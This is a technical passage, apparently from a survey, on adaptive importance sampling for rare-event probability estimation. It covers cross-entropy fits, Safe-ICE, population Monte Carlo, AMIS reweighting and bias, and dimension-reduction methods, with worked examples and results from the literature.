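Intermediate thresholds and blurred edges both depend on a score that separates near misses from ordinary runs. If a program returns only 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, nearly every pilot run scores 0, so the threshold stays at 0, all the runs count as elite, and the refit changes nothing. No choice of proposal family solves this problem, so the user has to find a graded score.

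Even with a good score, the early fits can be difficult because a few runs may carry most of the weight in each one. Lorek and co-authors therefore split the work into two stages. The first stage repeatedly fits a Gaussian mixture to the elite runs, without weights, until the mixture reaches the failure region. The second stage restores the weights and fits the mixture at the real threshold. In the Z ≥ 5 example, the unweighted means would move from 0 to 1.75, 3.51 and 5.26, without the slowdown shown in the table.

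They also tested whether a gradient search could replace the first stage. On a function with three peaks, 1,000 gradient ascents from random starting points near the origin found only two of the peaks, while the mixtures had components on all three.

But the score doesn't always rise as runs move towards a failure region. Gao and Karniadakis test a system with two inputs and three failure regions. At their highest threshold, failure means a score of at least 0, and the origin scores −4.5. From there to the third region, the score first falls to about −6.1 at (−2, −2), then rises to 0 at about (−3.2, −3.2). An algorithm that favours high scores will therefore move away from this region.

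We calculate that the third region accounts for about 23% of p. With three mixture components, the improved method's estimates averaged 24% too low over 50 repetitions but varied by only 7%. This agreement would have falsely reassured an analyst who repeated the whole procedure several times. With six components, the average error rose to 31%.

Gao and Karniadakis's variant, Safe-ICE, adds a heavy-tailed distribution to the proposal. The first round draws every run from this distribution, so some runs land far from the origin however nearby runs score. The distribution's share of the proposal then falls as σₜ shrinks. The average error dropped to 8%, with a variation of 15%. These figures are about what we would expect if Safe-ICE found the third region in roughly two thirds of the repetitions. Scattering the first runs widely is sensible, but it works only if the missing region is large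 enough for about 1,000 runs to hit it.

### Collapse onto one region

Minimising the forward divergence favours proposals that cover every failure region, but a proposal fitted to a finite sample can still miss some. Once the proposal has drifted towards one region, it rarely produces runs in the others. Those runs would have very large weights and would correct the fit, but only if they appeared in the sample. This happened in Owen's example with two equally likely ways to fail.

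A mixture with enough components helps, but adding more than necessary can make the estimate worse. Gao and Karniadakis tried the improved method on a system with four failure regions. At the threshold they used, p is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and two of the regions account for over 99% of it. The average error was 4% with two components and 58% with four, and with four the standard deviation of the estimates was as large as their mean.

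Safe-ICE starts with 20 components and removes the unnecessary ones during the fit. After the usual update, it adds to each component's share πₖ the amount

βπₖ (log πₖ − Σ πₛ log πₛ)

This is negative for components with small shares, and the algorithm deletes any component whose share reaches zero. On the same problem, the average error was 1.5%, and Safe-ICE took 3.3 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 and 11.7 for the fixed mixtures.

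Gao and Karniadakis tested at most 20 inputs. They acknowledge that the heavy-tailed part helps little in high dimensions, where nearly all of the nominal probability lies at about the same distance from the origin. Lorek and colleagues ran Safe-ICE on a problem with 40 inputs and p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ and got an estimate of 9 × 10⁻²⁴. They used a third party's code, so the implementation may be partly at fault.

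### Tails that are too thin

A cross-entropy fit can have infinite variance even when it solves the optimisation problem exactly. Lorek and colleagues show this for Z ≥ 4. If both the mean and the variance are free, the best normal proposal has mean 4.23 and variance 0.047, because the failures cluster just above 4. For a normal proposal with variance s, the integrand of the second moment, f²/q, behaves in the tail like

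exp(−x² + x²/(2s))

which grows without limit if s is below 1/2.

The infinite variance does little harm in this example. We calculate that with 10,000 runs, the thin-tailed proposal typically gives an estimate about 1% off, while N(4.23, 1), whose variance is finite, gives a standard error of about 2%. The variance is infinite because of runs far above 5, but failures above 5 make up less than 1% of p.

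Thin tails are more harmful while the algorithm is still searching. Suppose that each round fits a normal, without weights, to the top 20% of the runs. The standard deviation then shrinks by a factor of 0.47 per round, and the steps shrink with it, so the mean never gets past 2.6. Smoothing with α = 0.75 raises this limit only to 2.9. This probably explains much of why Lorek and colleagues' first stage, when run with unrestricted covariances, estimated the probability of |Z| > 4 as zero and failed in all 20 evaluations on four of their seven main benchmarks. The failure region in one of these four consists of two discs. An estimate from a normal proposal can't have infinite variance on a bounded region, so the proposal's collapse must have caused that failure.

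They address this by setting a lower limit on the covariance of every mixture component. If the nominal distribution is normal with covariance Σ, they write each component's covariance as LLᵀ + ½Σ, where L is a free matrix. They prove that the variance is finite whenever every component's covariance exceeds ½Σ in all directions. The proof bounds the mixture from below by one of its components and uses the tail calculation above. During the first stage, they temporarily relax the limit if the thresholds stop rising. With this restriction, none of their methods gave a zero or infinite estimate on any of the seven benchmarks. For |Z| > 4, the two-stage method with a forward-divergence fit had a relative error of 0.5% with 100,000 runs.

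An older safeguard is the defensive mixture, which Tim Hesterberg described in 1995:

q(x) = λf(x) + (1 − λ)q(x; v)

The half-and-half mixture of nominal and tilted runs described earlier is the case λ = 1/2. A smaller λ wastes fewer runs but raises the limit on the weights, which is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight grows by more than 11% compared with using q(x; v) alone. Mixing works for any nominal distribution, unlike the covariance limit.

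On the benchmark with two discs, Lorek and colleagues found a relative error of 7.5% with a defensive mixture, 1.8% with the covariance limit and 0.7% with the limit and both stages. They fitted all three by minimising the reverse divergence. The variance is finite on this benchmark even without protection against thin tails, so the comparison measures only how well each method fits the failure region.

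Lorek and colleagues warn that finite variance does not guarantee stable results with a fixed number of runs, and their experiments show this. One benchmark has 100 standard normal inputs and counts a failure when their scaled sum exceeds 3.5, which has probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. This problem is easy to solve with a single tilt. They trained a 16-component mixture by the multilevel algorithm with the covariance limit, then evaluated it 20 times with 100,000 runs each. The estimates ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, although every evaluation contained failures. The spread was similar on a benchmark based on an image classifier, even though its failure region is just as simple because they replaced the classifier's loss with a linear approximation.

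The limit is weak in high dimensions because the effects of a wrong variance in many irrelevant inputs multiply, as they do with design-point proposals. A variance of 0.6 satisfies the theorem, but it raises m₂ by a factor of 1.34 for one irrelevant input and about 4 × 10¹² for 99 of them. The theorem covers both versions of the two-stage method, but on the 100-input benchmark the relative error was 0.6% with a reverse-divergence fit and 19% with a forward-divergence fit.

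Limiting the covariance can also make a good fit worse. On the 40-input problem, the multilevel algorithm had a relative error of 0.9% without the limit and 3.3% with it. But on the 100-input problem, its estimate was zero without the limit.

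## Adaptive multiple importance sampling and population Monte Carlo

The cross-entropy method discards its pilot runs and bases the estimate on a fresh sample from the last proposal, which is wasteful if each run takes an hour. Two families of methods from Bayesian statistics instead combine runs from many proposals. Population Monte Carlo uses a collection of proposals side by side. Adaptive multiple importance sampling (AMIS) uses one proposal per round and recomputes the weights of all earlier runs each time.

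Adaptive multiple importance sampling and population Monte Carlo are designed for target densities that can be evaluated only up to a constant. The zero-variance distribution g is such a target. Its unknown constant is p, which the average importance weight estimates.

### Population Monte Carlo

Olivier Cappé and colleagues introduced population Monte Carlo in 2004. Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Population Monte Carlo*, describe the standard version. It starts with N proposals q₁, …, q_N, typically normal distributions with fixed covariances, and repeats four steps:

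1. Draw one run xᵢ from each proposal qᵢ.
2. Give each run the standard weight I(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ).
3. Pick N of these runs at random, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
4. Centre the next N proposals on the runs picked.

Step 3, resampling, moves proposals towards the failures without a gradient or a fitted model, but it can lose a failure region by chance. Suppose a region holds 1% of p and there are 100 proposals. Even if the weights represent the region perfectly, one round of resampling has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of picking no run from it. Elvira and colleagues therefore also tested a version that draws several runs from each proposal and chooses that proposal's successor only from its own runs.

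They also replace the standard weight with a mixture weight:

w(x) = I(x)f(x) / [(1/N) Σ qⱼ(x)]

The denominator is now the average of all the proposals' densities, whichever proposal produced the run. Researchers call this a "deterministic mixture" weight because each proposal contributes a fixed number of runs. If the proposals are chosen in advance, the estimator remains unbiased, because summing over the proposals cancels the sum in the denominator. Elvira and colleagues prove that it also has lower variance than the estimator with standard weights.

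### Two proposals with different weights

Failure again means Z ≥ 5 for a standard normal Z. Suppose half of the runs come from N(5, 1) and half from N(8, 1). N(8, 1) rarely produces runs just above 5, but if it produces one at 5.1, the standard weight is about 530 times p. The mixture weight is only about 16 times p, because N(5, 1) often produces such runs.

A relative error of 10% takes about 23,000 runs in total with standard weights and about 1,100 with mixture weights, which is roughly as many as if the analyst ignored every run from N(8, 1). Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009) also note in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* that merging runs with their standard weights lets one proposal with infinite variance ruin the estimate, however good the others are.

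The choice of weight also matters when the proposals cover different failure regions. Take the earlier example where failure means Z ≥ 5 or Z ≤ −5.2, with half of the runs from N(5, 1) and half from N(−5.2, 1). With standard weights, each half separately estimates all of p, but in practice it contains failures from only one region. One half gives about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ and the other about 1.00 × 10⁻⁷, so their average is about half the true value of 3.86 × 10⁻⁷. Mixture weights are almost exactly twice as large here, so they give the right answer.

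### Reweighting every past run

AMIS applies the mixture weight across rounds. In round t, the algorithm of Cornuet and colleagues does the following:

1. Draw Nₜ runs from the current proposal qₜ and simulate them.
2. Evaluate the new runs under every proposal used so far, and the old runs under qₜ.
3. Give every run, old or new, the weight I(x)f(x) / Σ (Nₗ/Ωₜ) qₗ(x), where the sum covers rounds 1 to t and Ωₜ is the total number of runs so far.
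4. Fit the next proposal to all the runs with their new weights, for example by matching the mean and covariance.

A poor early proposal has little lasting effect on the estimate, because the densities of better proposals soon dominate the denominator of the weights. Reweighting needs no new simulations, since the program can store each run's nominal density and whether it failed.

Cornuet and colleagues compared AMIS with the same adaptive scheme under standard weights on a banana-shaped target. In 20 dimensions, the mean squared error in estimating the first coordinate's mean was 0.008 with AMIS and 0.032 with standard weights. In five dimensions, the two errors were nearly equal. They repeated each experiment only ten times, and the target was an ordinary distribution rather than a rare failure.

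### Why reuse causes bias

Under standard weights, adapting the proposal causes no bias. No matter how earlier runs influenced the choice of qₜ, a new run from qₜ has an average weight of exactly p, provided that qₜ covers the failure region. The accumulated error is therefore a martingale, meaning that each new run changes it by zero on average. Delyon and Portier (2018) used this property to prove a central limit theorem in *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling*. Under their conditions, the limiting variance is the same as if the analyst had known the best proposal in the family from the start.

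They note that the proof doesn't work for mixture weights, because the weight of an early run then depends on later proposals, which themselves depend on that run.

A small example shows the resulting bias. Suppose only inputs a and b cause failure, each with nominal probability p/2. The first proposal picks each with probability 0.5. The second gives probability 0.9 to whichever input the first run drew and 0.1 to the other. The estimate from one run of each proposal averages exactly p under standard weights.

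With mixture weights, the input found first has an average density of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 and a weight of 0.71p. The other input has an average density of 0.3 and a weight of 1.67p. The average estimate is only 0.76p, because the second proposal gives more probability to whichever input the first run happened to find, which retroactively lowers that run's weight.

With many runs per round, each run has little effect on later proposals, so this bias is usually small. But Cornuet and colleagues could not prove that it disappears as the number of rounds grows. They proved convergence only when the number of rounds is fixed and the last sample grows without limit, which makes the earlier runs irrelevant. They note that using a separate set of runs to choose the proposals removes the bias but loses some of the benefit of reusing runs.

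### What the convergence proofs require

Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proved that the estimate from a modified algorithm converges as the number of rounds grows. The modified algorithm fits each proposal only to the latest round's samples, using standard weights, and applies the mixture weights once at the end. The proof assumes that certain second moments are finite and that the sum of 1/Nₜ over all rounds is finite, where Nₜ is the number of samples in round t. The sum is finite if Nₜ grows like t², but not if it is proportional to t.

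Marin and colleagues tested the modified algorithm on a problem in population genetics, using 45 rounds with 100t samples in round t. The theorem doesn't cover this growth rate, but the modified algorithm still approximated the target better than the original AMIS did. They suggest that bias accumulates in the original algorithm's fits. Delyon and Portier object that the modified algorithm leaves most of the earlier computation unused each time it updates the proposal.

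Thijssen and Kappen (2018), in *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions*, kept the standard weights and allowed any rule for adapting the proposal. Their proof requires the weighted runs to have a moment of order slightly above one that stays bounded. They show with an example that some such condition is necessary. The nominal distribution is standard normal, and one run is drawn from each of a series of proposals that drift away from it, N(1, 1), N(2, 1), N(3, 1) and so on. Every weighted run is unbiased, but their average tends to zero instead of the correct 0.71.

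Thijssen and Kappen drop the first half of the rounds to limit the damage from poor early proposals, and the estimator remains consistent. In their experiments on diffusion processes, this performed about as well as mixture weights with a fraction of the computation. Choosing the cutoff to maximise the effective sample size uses the runs more efficiently but no longer guarantees consistency.

*Safe adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2019) builds the proposal from a smoothed version of the earlier runs and adds a heavy-tailed component, much like a defensive mixture. If that component's share shrinks to zero slowly enough, the estimate has the same limiting variance as with the best possible proposal. However, *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) reports that the original AMIS still has no convergence theory.

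### Combining population Monte Carlo with cross-entropy

Standard population Monte Carlo has trouble starting when failures are rare, because if no run fails, every weight is zero and there is nothing to resample. Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021), in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, solve this with the multilevel thresholds of the cross-entropy method. In each round, their algorithm draws K runs from each of N normal proposals, then uses mixture weights to refit each proposal to its own runs above the current threshold. Runs far from the other proposals get larger weights, which helps keep the proposals apart.

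The derivation replaces the log of the mixture density at each run with the log density of the proposal that produced the run. The mixture density is at least 1/N times the density of any single proposal, so the algorithm maximises a lower bound on the cross-entropy objective. Miller and colleagues incorrectly present the replacement as an equality.

They compared the hybrid with two versions of population Monte Carlo on three structural problems with two inputs. Local resampling chooses each new proposal from its predecessor's own runs, while global resampling chooses from all the runs together. Each method used 50,000 runs over 20 rounds. The relative root mean squared errors over 1,000 repetitions were:

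| Failure probability | Local resampling | Global resampling | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 × 10⁻³ | 4.2% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 8.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 2.22 × 10⁻³ | 5.4% | 66% | 2.3% |

The problem in the last row has four ways to fail. Global resampling probably did so badly there because it can leave a whole failure region without a proposal.

Another test used up to 50 inputs and a flat failure boundary, with p ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The hybrid outperformed both resampling methods as the number of inputs grew, but it used 640,000 runs, while a single well-chosen tilt can estimate p to within 10% with about 570. Miller and colleagues report that high-dimensional problems were very difficult unless they updated only the means, not the covariances, in the first half of the rounds.

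They also estimated the probability that a piece of debris would pass within 50 metres of either of two satellites. The hybrid gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ from 160,000 runs, and plain simulation gave 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ from a million. The plain estimate is based on about 111 failures, so it confirms the hybrid's answer only to within about 10%.

### Error bounds for proposals learned from data

A different kind of result covers proposals that come from a pilot sample and then stay fixed. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, consider N pilot runs drawn approximately from the target, a density fitted to them, and n fresh runs from that density. They measure the quality of the fit by A, the expected value of ∫|q − g| dx when the target is the zero-variance distribution. The average of |p̂/p − 1| is then at most

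(1/√n) [1 + (4nA)^(1/3)]^(3/2)

As n grows, the bound approaches 2√A rather than zero, so with A = 0.02 it never falls below 28%. The bound can be very pessimistic. A proposal that matches g except that it almost omits a region containing 1% of p also has A ≈ 0.02, but in practice its estimate is only about 1% too low. Still, Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no bound proportional to 1/√n can hold for all targets.

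Such a bound holds if the proposal includes a fixed heavy-tailed component and the target meets certain tail conditions. If the fitted density's mean integrated squared error falls like N^(−2η) and the heavy-tailed component's weight shrinks like N^(−η/2), then the bound on the relative error for the zero-variance distribution is proportional to N^(−η/4)/√n.

The benefit of extra pilot runs falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. A standard kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability at each pilot run, has η = 2/(4 + d) for d inputs. A million times more pilot runs would therefore reduce the bound by a factor of about 4 with one input, but only 1.3 with 20 inputs. The theory also assumes that the pilot sample already represents all the failures, and getting such a sample is the hard part of a rare-failure problem.

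### Comparison with the cross-entropy method

Reusing pilot runs saves some model runs, but not always many. For Z ≥ 5, the cross-entropy method needed four rounds of 1,000 pilot runs to find its proposal. Reusing those 4,000 runs with mixture weights would give an estimate with a relative error of about 7%, ignoring the small bias from adaptation. Without reuse, cross-entropy would need about 1,100 fresh runs to match that error, so reuse saves roughly a fifth of the total. Most of the pilot runs come from early proposals that rarely produce failures, so they add little information.

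The savings require evaluating old densities. With K rounds of M runs, AMIS needs about K²M density evaluations, compared with KM for standard weights. For 100 rounds of 1,000 runs, it needs about ten million evaluations, which take ten seconds at one microsecond each. This is negligible if a model run takes a minute. But for diffusion processes, Thijssen and Kappen note that evaluating a weight takes about as much computation as simulating a run, so reweighting would eventually take most of the computing time.

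*Asynchronous, Generation-Free ABC* (Herold, Götz and Schug, 2026) reduces this computation by approximating the mixture of past proposals with a limited number of snapshots. The method searches for simulator parameters that reproduce observed data. It updates the proposal whenever a simulation finishes, so no processor waits for the slowest run in a round. In one hour on a tissue simulator, it completed 2.1 to 2.4 times as many runs as a program that works in rounds. The consistency proof requires the snapshot mixture to become exact in the limit.

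Both kinds of reuse still need a graded score, because AMIS also needs intermediate thresholds or a blurred failure boundary to get started. Herold and colleagues use a smooth function of the mismatch between simulated and observed data, and gradually narrow that function. They store every mismatch, so they can reweight every simulation at the final width without rerunning any.

Using many proposals makes it easier to keep several failure regions once the algorithm has found them, but finding them still depends heavily on the first sample. Marin and colleagues warn that if the first sample misses a region, the algorithm has almost no chance of finding it later. Cornuet and colleagues therefore used half of their 200,000 runs in the banana test for the first sample, after adjusting its spread to maximise the effective sample size. For a very rare failure, the samples used for that adjustment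 would usually contain no failures to guide it.

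## High-dimensional inputs and dimension reduction

Fitted proposals that work well with five inputs often fail with a hundred. A model of a steel plate whose stiffness varies from place to place can have almost a thousand inputs, and a proposal that is slightly wrong in each of them can be useless overall. The main remedy is to change the distribution only in the few directions that affect failure. A direction can be any weighted combination of inputs, such as their average.

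### How small errors multiply

When the inputs are independent, the weight of a run is a product with one factor per input, so the effects of errors in irrelevant inputs multiply. An error of e in the mean of an irrelevant standard normal input multiplies the relative second moment m₂ by exp(e²). Using a variance of s instead of 1 multiplies m₂ by s/√(2s − 1) if s > 1/2.

An error of 0.1 in one input's mean multiplies m₂ by only 1.01, but the same error in 1,000 inputs multiplies it by exp(10), or about 22,000. A variance of 1.1 multiplies m₂ by 1.004 for one input and by about 63 for 1,000 inputs. With a variance of 0.9, the factor for 1,000 inputs is about 500.

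These factors depend on the errors, and extra inputs do no harm by themselves. An error of 0.1 in each of 1,000 means shifts the centre of the proposal by √10, or about 3.2 units. An error of √10 in the mean of a single irrelevant input would do the same damage. This is why design-point proposals can still work with many inputs.

The geometry of normal samples explains why the variance matters so much. The squared distance of a run from the origin is a sum of d squared inputs, with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The distance is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. With 1,000 inputs, nearly every run lies in a thin shell between 30 and 33 units from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has so little volume that runs almost never land there. A proposal with variance 1.1 has its shell at 33.2 instead of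 31.6, more than two standard deviations too far out. With variance 1.2, the shells barely overlap, and m₂ grows by a factor of about 1.3 million.

Fitted proposals make such errors because they have many parameters. For d inputs, a normal distribution with a free covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 5,050 for 100 inputs and 500,500 for 1,000. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) notes that fitting these parameters takes many runs, even if the runs come from a good earlier proposal.

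If the analyst fits the proposal to M direct draws from the target, each parameter adds about 1/(2M) to the forward divergence when M is large. With 100 inputs and 5,000 draws, the covariance matrix adds about 0.5, so by the exp(D) rule the estimate needs about 1.6 times as many runs. With smaller samples, the increase in divergence can be much larger than this formula predicts. It is about 7 with 500 draws and more than 35 with 200, and in the latter case the estimate would need over 10¹⁵ runs.

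### Finding the directions that matter from gradients

Felipe Uribe, Iason Papaioannou, Youssef Marzouk and Daniel Straub developed a version of the cross-entropy method that fits the proposal only in selected directions (*Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*). Like the improved cross-entropy method, it replaces the failure indicator with a smooth function h(x) between 0 and 1. The gradient of log h points in the direction that moves a run toward failure fastest. If changing the inputs in some direction never affects the score, the gradient has no component in that direction.

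The method collects these gradients in a matrix,

H = E[∇log h(x) ∇log h(x)ᵀ]

where the average is over the blurred target, whose density is proportional to f(x)h(x). The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that matter most for failure. Uribe and his co-authors call the space they span the failure-informed subspace.

Suppose that the analyst keeps the r leading eigenvectors. Among all distributions that differ from the nominal one only in these directions, the closest to the blurred target has a forward divergence from it of at most

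½(λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d)

where λᵣ₊₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues left out. The analyst can therefore set a tolerance and keep just enough directions to meet it. The tests used a tolerance of 0.01, which by the exp(D) rule costs almost nothing. The fitted normal proposal adds a second divergence, because the ideal distribution in the r chosen directions usually isn't normal.

Each round of the algorithm works as follows:

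1. Draw runs from the current proposal and compute the score of each.
2. Choose the amount of blurring, as in the improved cross-entropy method.
3. Compute the gradient for each run, estimate H as a weighted average, and select the leading directions.
4. Fit the mean and covariance of a normal distribution in those directions only.

The next proposal keeps the nominal distribution for the coordinates in all other directions. These coordinates contribute factors of exactly 1 to the weight, so the errors no longer multiply over all d inputs.

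Uribe and colleagues first tested the method on a failure that occurs when the scaled sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. They varied p from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰ and used 2, 358 and 1,000 inputs. The algorithm always selected one direction, and its relative error depended on neither p nor the number of inputs. The standard and improved cross-entropy methods with a single normal proposal performed worse as the number of inputs grew. A second test added curvature in two of the inputs. The algorithm selected two directions, and with 1,000 runs per round it estimated 6.61 × 10⁻⁶ for a true value of 6.62 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.74 × 10⁻⁶ for a true value of 4.73 × 10⁻⁶.

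The most realistic test was a square steel plate with a hole in the middle, under a random load and with randomly varying stiffness. The model had 869 inputs, and the plate failed if the stress at a certain point exceeded 320 megapascals. The algorithm usually ended with three or four directions. In the setting that needed the least computation, it used an average of 2,396 model runs and 675 gradients, and estimated a failure probability of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 5%. Subset simulation, which multiplies estimates of several larger conditional probabilities, used 16,200 model runs and had a relative error of 21.5%.

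Subset simulation would need about 300,000 runs to match the 5%, so the saving is roughly a hundredfold. This saving depends on computing gradients efficiently. Uribe and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains all 869 derivatives by solving one more system of equations. Estimating the 675 gradients by changing one input at a time would take about 590,000 extra model runs, and subset simulation would then need fewer runs overall.

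The failure-informed method keeps all 869 inputs random and leaves most directions at their nominal distribution. The random stiffness is a sum of 868 patterns, and simplifying the model by dropping the less important ones would instead remove some of the randomness and so change p.

### Finding them without gradients

Many programs can't supply gradients, but the failing runs contain information about the important directions. Conditioning on failure usually moves the mean and changes the variance in an important direction, while the variance in an irrelevant direction stays at 1. *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2021) therefore uses the covariance matrix of the failing runs. It keeps the matrix's variances in k directions and sets the variance to 1 in all the others.

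They prove which directions are best. For every eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix, compute

ℓ(λ) = λ − 1 − log λ

This is zero at λ = 1 and grows as λ moves away from 1 on either side. Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest values of ℓ minimises the forward divergence among all normal proposals of this form. To choose k, the method sorts the values of ℓ and finds the largest gap between consecutive values.

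In their first test, a run fails when the scaled sum of the 100 inputs exceeds 3, which has probability 1.35 × 10⁻³. The failing runs have variance 0.07 in the direction of the sum and 1 in every other direction. When the covariance matrix is estimated from 500 failing runs, the 99 eigenvalues that should equal 1 range from about 0.4 to 1.8. The function ℓ is flat near 1, so it is below 0.4 for all of these eigenvalues. It is about 1.7 for the direction of the sum, which is therefore easy to identify.

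El Masri and his co-authors fitted several proposals to 500 failing runs, drew 2,000 new runs from each, and repeated the procedure 50 times:

| Covariance matrix of the proposal | Error of the average estimate | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance of the failures | −0.6% | 2.5% |
| All 5,050 entries estimated | −26% | 90% |
| One estimated eigenvector | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Direction of the average failure | −0.4% | 3.7% |

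Their reported divergences imply that using the full estimated covariance matrix adds about 7.5 to the forward divergence. By the exp(D) rule, it then needs about 1,800 times as many runs, so it isn't surprising that 2,000 were too few. The variance would be a poor guide here, because it is infinite even with the true covariance, where the estimates varied by only 2.5%. It is infinite because 0.07 is below the limit of 1/2 derived for thin-tailed proposals.

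The last row uses an older and simpler method that changes the variance only along the line from the origin to the average failing run. It did slightly better than the eigenvector, probably because the average requires estimating only 100 numbers. But it can't handle a failure region that requires changing the variance in several directions.

The test shows that the directions are good, but not that the whole method saves work. El Masri and colleagues obtained the 500 failing runs by plain simulation, which takes about 370,000 runs in total, and didn't count those runs. That many runs would already be enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 4.5%, without importance sampling. A practical algorithm has to estimate the covariance matrix from weighted runs, which contain less information. Jason Beh, Jérôme Morio and Florian Simatos (2025, cited in *Consistency considerations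 for rare-event importance sampling*) have since studied a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour, in covariance matrices estimated this way.

El Masri and his co-authors also ran the failure-informed method on the tests where gradients required no extra model runs. It outperformed their own method, so gradients are worth using when they take little computation.

### Modelling direction and distance separately

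Another way to limit the number of parameters is to choose a family of proposals that suits the shell. The von Mises-Fisher-Nakagami distribution writes a run as x = Ra, where R is its distance from the origin and a is a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. It draws the two independently:

- the direction a has density proportional to exp(κμ·a), so it clusters around a central direction μ, more tightly for larger κ
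- the distance R has a Nakagami distribution, with density proportional to R^(2m−1) exp(−mR²/Ω)

The nominal distribution belongs to this family, with κ = 0, m = d/2 and Ω = d. A proposal can therefore concentrate samples in the direction of the failures while keeping them in the shell. The family has d + 3 parameters, or 103 for 100 inputs, compared with 5,150 for a normal with a free mean and covariance. In El Masri and colleagues' test, proposals from this family had an average error of −0.5% and a spread of 4.1%, about as good as the normal proposals with one adjusted direction.

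It does particularly well if failure depends on the distance from the origin. In the earlier example, a system with 100 inputs fails if |x| ≥ 15, and a design-point proposal was wrong by more than ten orders of magnitude. A proposal with κ = 0 and a typical distance just above 15 covers every failure, and we calculate that about 1,000 runs would give a relative error of 10%.

However, the directions must be spread symmetrically around μ, so one such distribution can't fit a region that is wide in one direction and narrow in another. A mixture of several is more flexible. Gao and Karniadakis point out that the thin tail of R slows the search when p is very small, so Safe-ICE includes a heavy-tailed part. According to Uribe and colleagues, such families are practical in the cross-entropy method only up to around a hundred inputs, because fitting even d + 3 parameters per component takes many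 runs.

### Replacing the model where the proposal samples

If each run solves a differential equation, even a few thousand runs may take too long. A surrogate is a fast approximation trained on runs of the real model. With 100 input variables, it is very hard to build a surrogate that is accurate everywhere, but the estimate only requires accuracy near the edge of the failure region. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) uses the evolving proposal to decide where to improve the surrogate.

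The method first trains a neural network on 512 model runs from the nominal distribution. The first part compresses the 100 inputs to ten numbers, and the second predicts the score from them. In each round, the program draws 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and picks 70, giving priority to those whose predicted score is close to the threshold and whose ten numbers differ from those of earlier runs. It then runs the real model on these 70, retrains the network, and uses the network's predictions to fit the next proposal, a mixture of von Mises-Fisher-Nakagami distributions.

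The method was tested on three differential equations with 100 random inputs. The table gives average estimates over 50 repetitions, with a reference value from a much larger simulation.

| Test | Reference | Real model throughout | Surrogate | Surrogate, random choice of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nonlinear heat equation | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
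| Heat conduction | 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

The estimates with the surrogate varied by 4% to 11% between repetitions. Choosing runs at random from the same candidates gave estimates 22% to 63% too low (last column), so the choice of runs matters a great deal. On the diffusion problem, an older method based on a Gaussian process stopped after 220 runs and estimated p to be zero.

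Gao and Karniadakis report about 220 model runs per estimate with the surrogate and 4,100 to 4,200 without it, a 19-fold reduction. But they trained the initial network once and divided its 512 runs among the 50 repetitions. A single estimate needs all 512 runs plus about three rounds of 70, or roughly 722 in total, so the reduction is nearly sixfold. The repetitions also share any errors in the initial network, so the reported variation may be too small.

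The final estimate uses the network's prediction of which runs fail, so it can be biased. Drawing more samples from the proposal doesn't reduce this bias, and the paper's error bound has one part for misclassified runs and another for sampling error. Running the real model on the final sample would remove the bias but require more model runs. The experiments also set the number of mixture components to the number of important failure regions, which a user usually doesn't know.

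The diffusion test is also easier than it looks. Solving its equation by hand gives the output as the integral of (1 − x)/a(x) from 0 to 1, where a(x) is the random coefficient. The coefficient varies by only about 10%, so the output is nearly a linear function of the 100 inputs, and failure depends almost entirely on one direction. A single tilt in that direction would give a relative error of 10% with about 410 runs of the real model and no surrogate.

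### Checking that few directions matter

Projection methods work only if failure depends mainly on a few directions in the input space. This is often true of physical models whose output is an average or a solution of a smoothing equation, because many small variations in the inputs then cancel out.

The most direct test is to look at the eigenvalues of H. If they fall sharply after the first few, a low-dimensional proposal can be accurate. Uribe and colleagues suggest that 2r log d to 10r log d gradients should be enough to estimate H, or about 50 to 270 for four directions and 869 inputs. Without gradients, the analyst can look for a gap in the values of ℓ. A simpler check is to take some failing runs, keep their coordinates in the chosen directions and redraw all the others from the nominal distribution. If the new runs seldom fail, the other directions matter too.

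The eigenvalue bound can make the algorithm keep more directions than it needs. For example, the boundary of the earlier paraboloid with 100 inputs curves slightly in 99 directions. We calculate that each of these adds about 0.01 to the bound when the boundary is blurred by σ = 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.01 would keep practically all of them. Yet the design-point proposal works well on this problem while changing only one direction. The eigenvalues also grow roughly like 1/σ as the blurring decreases, so the algorithm may keep more directions in later rounds even if the failure region is no more complicated.

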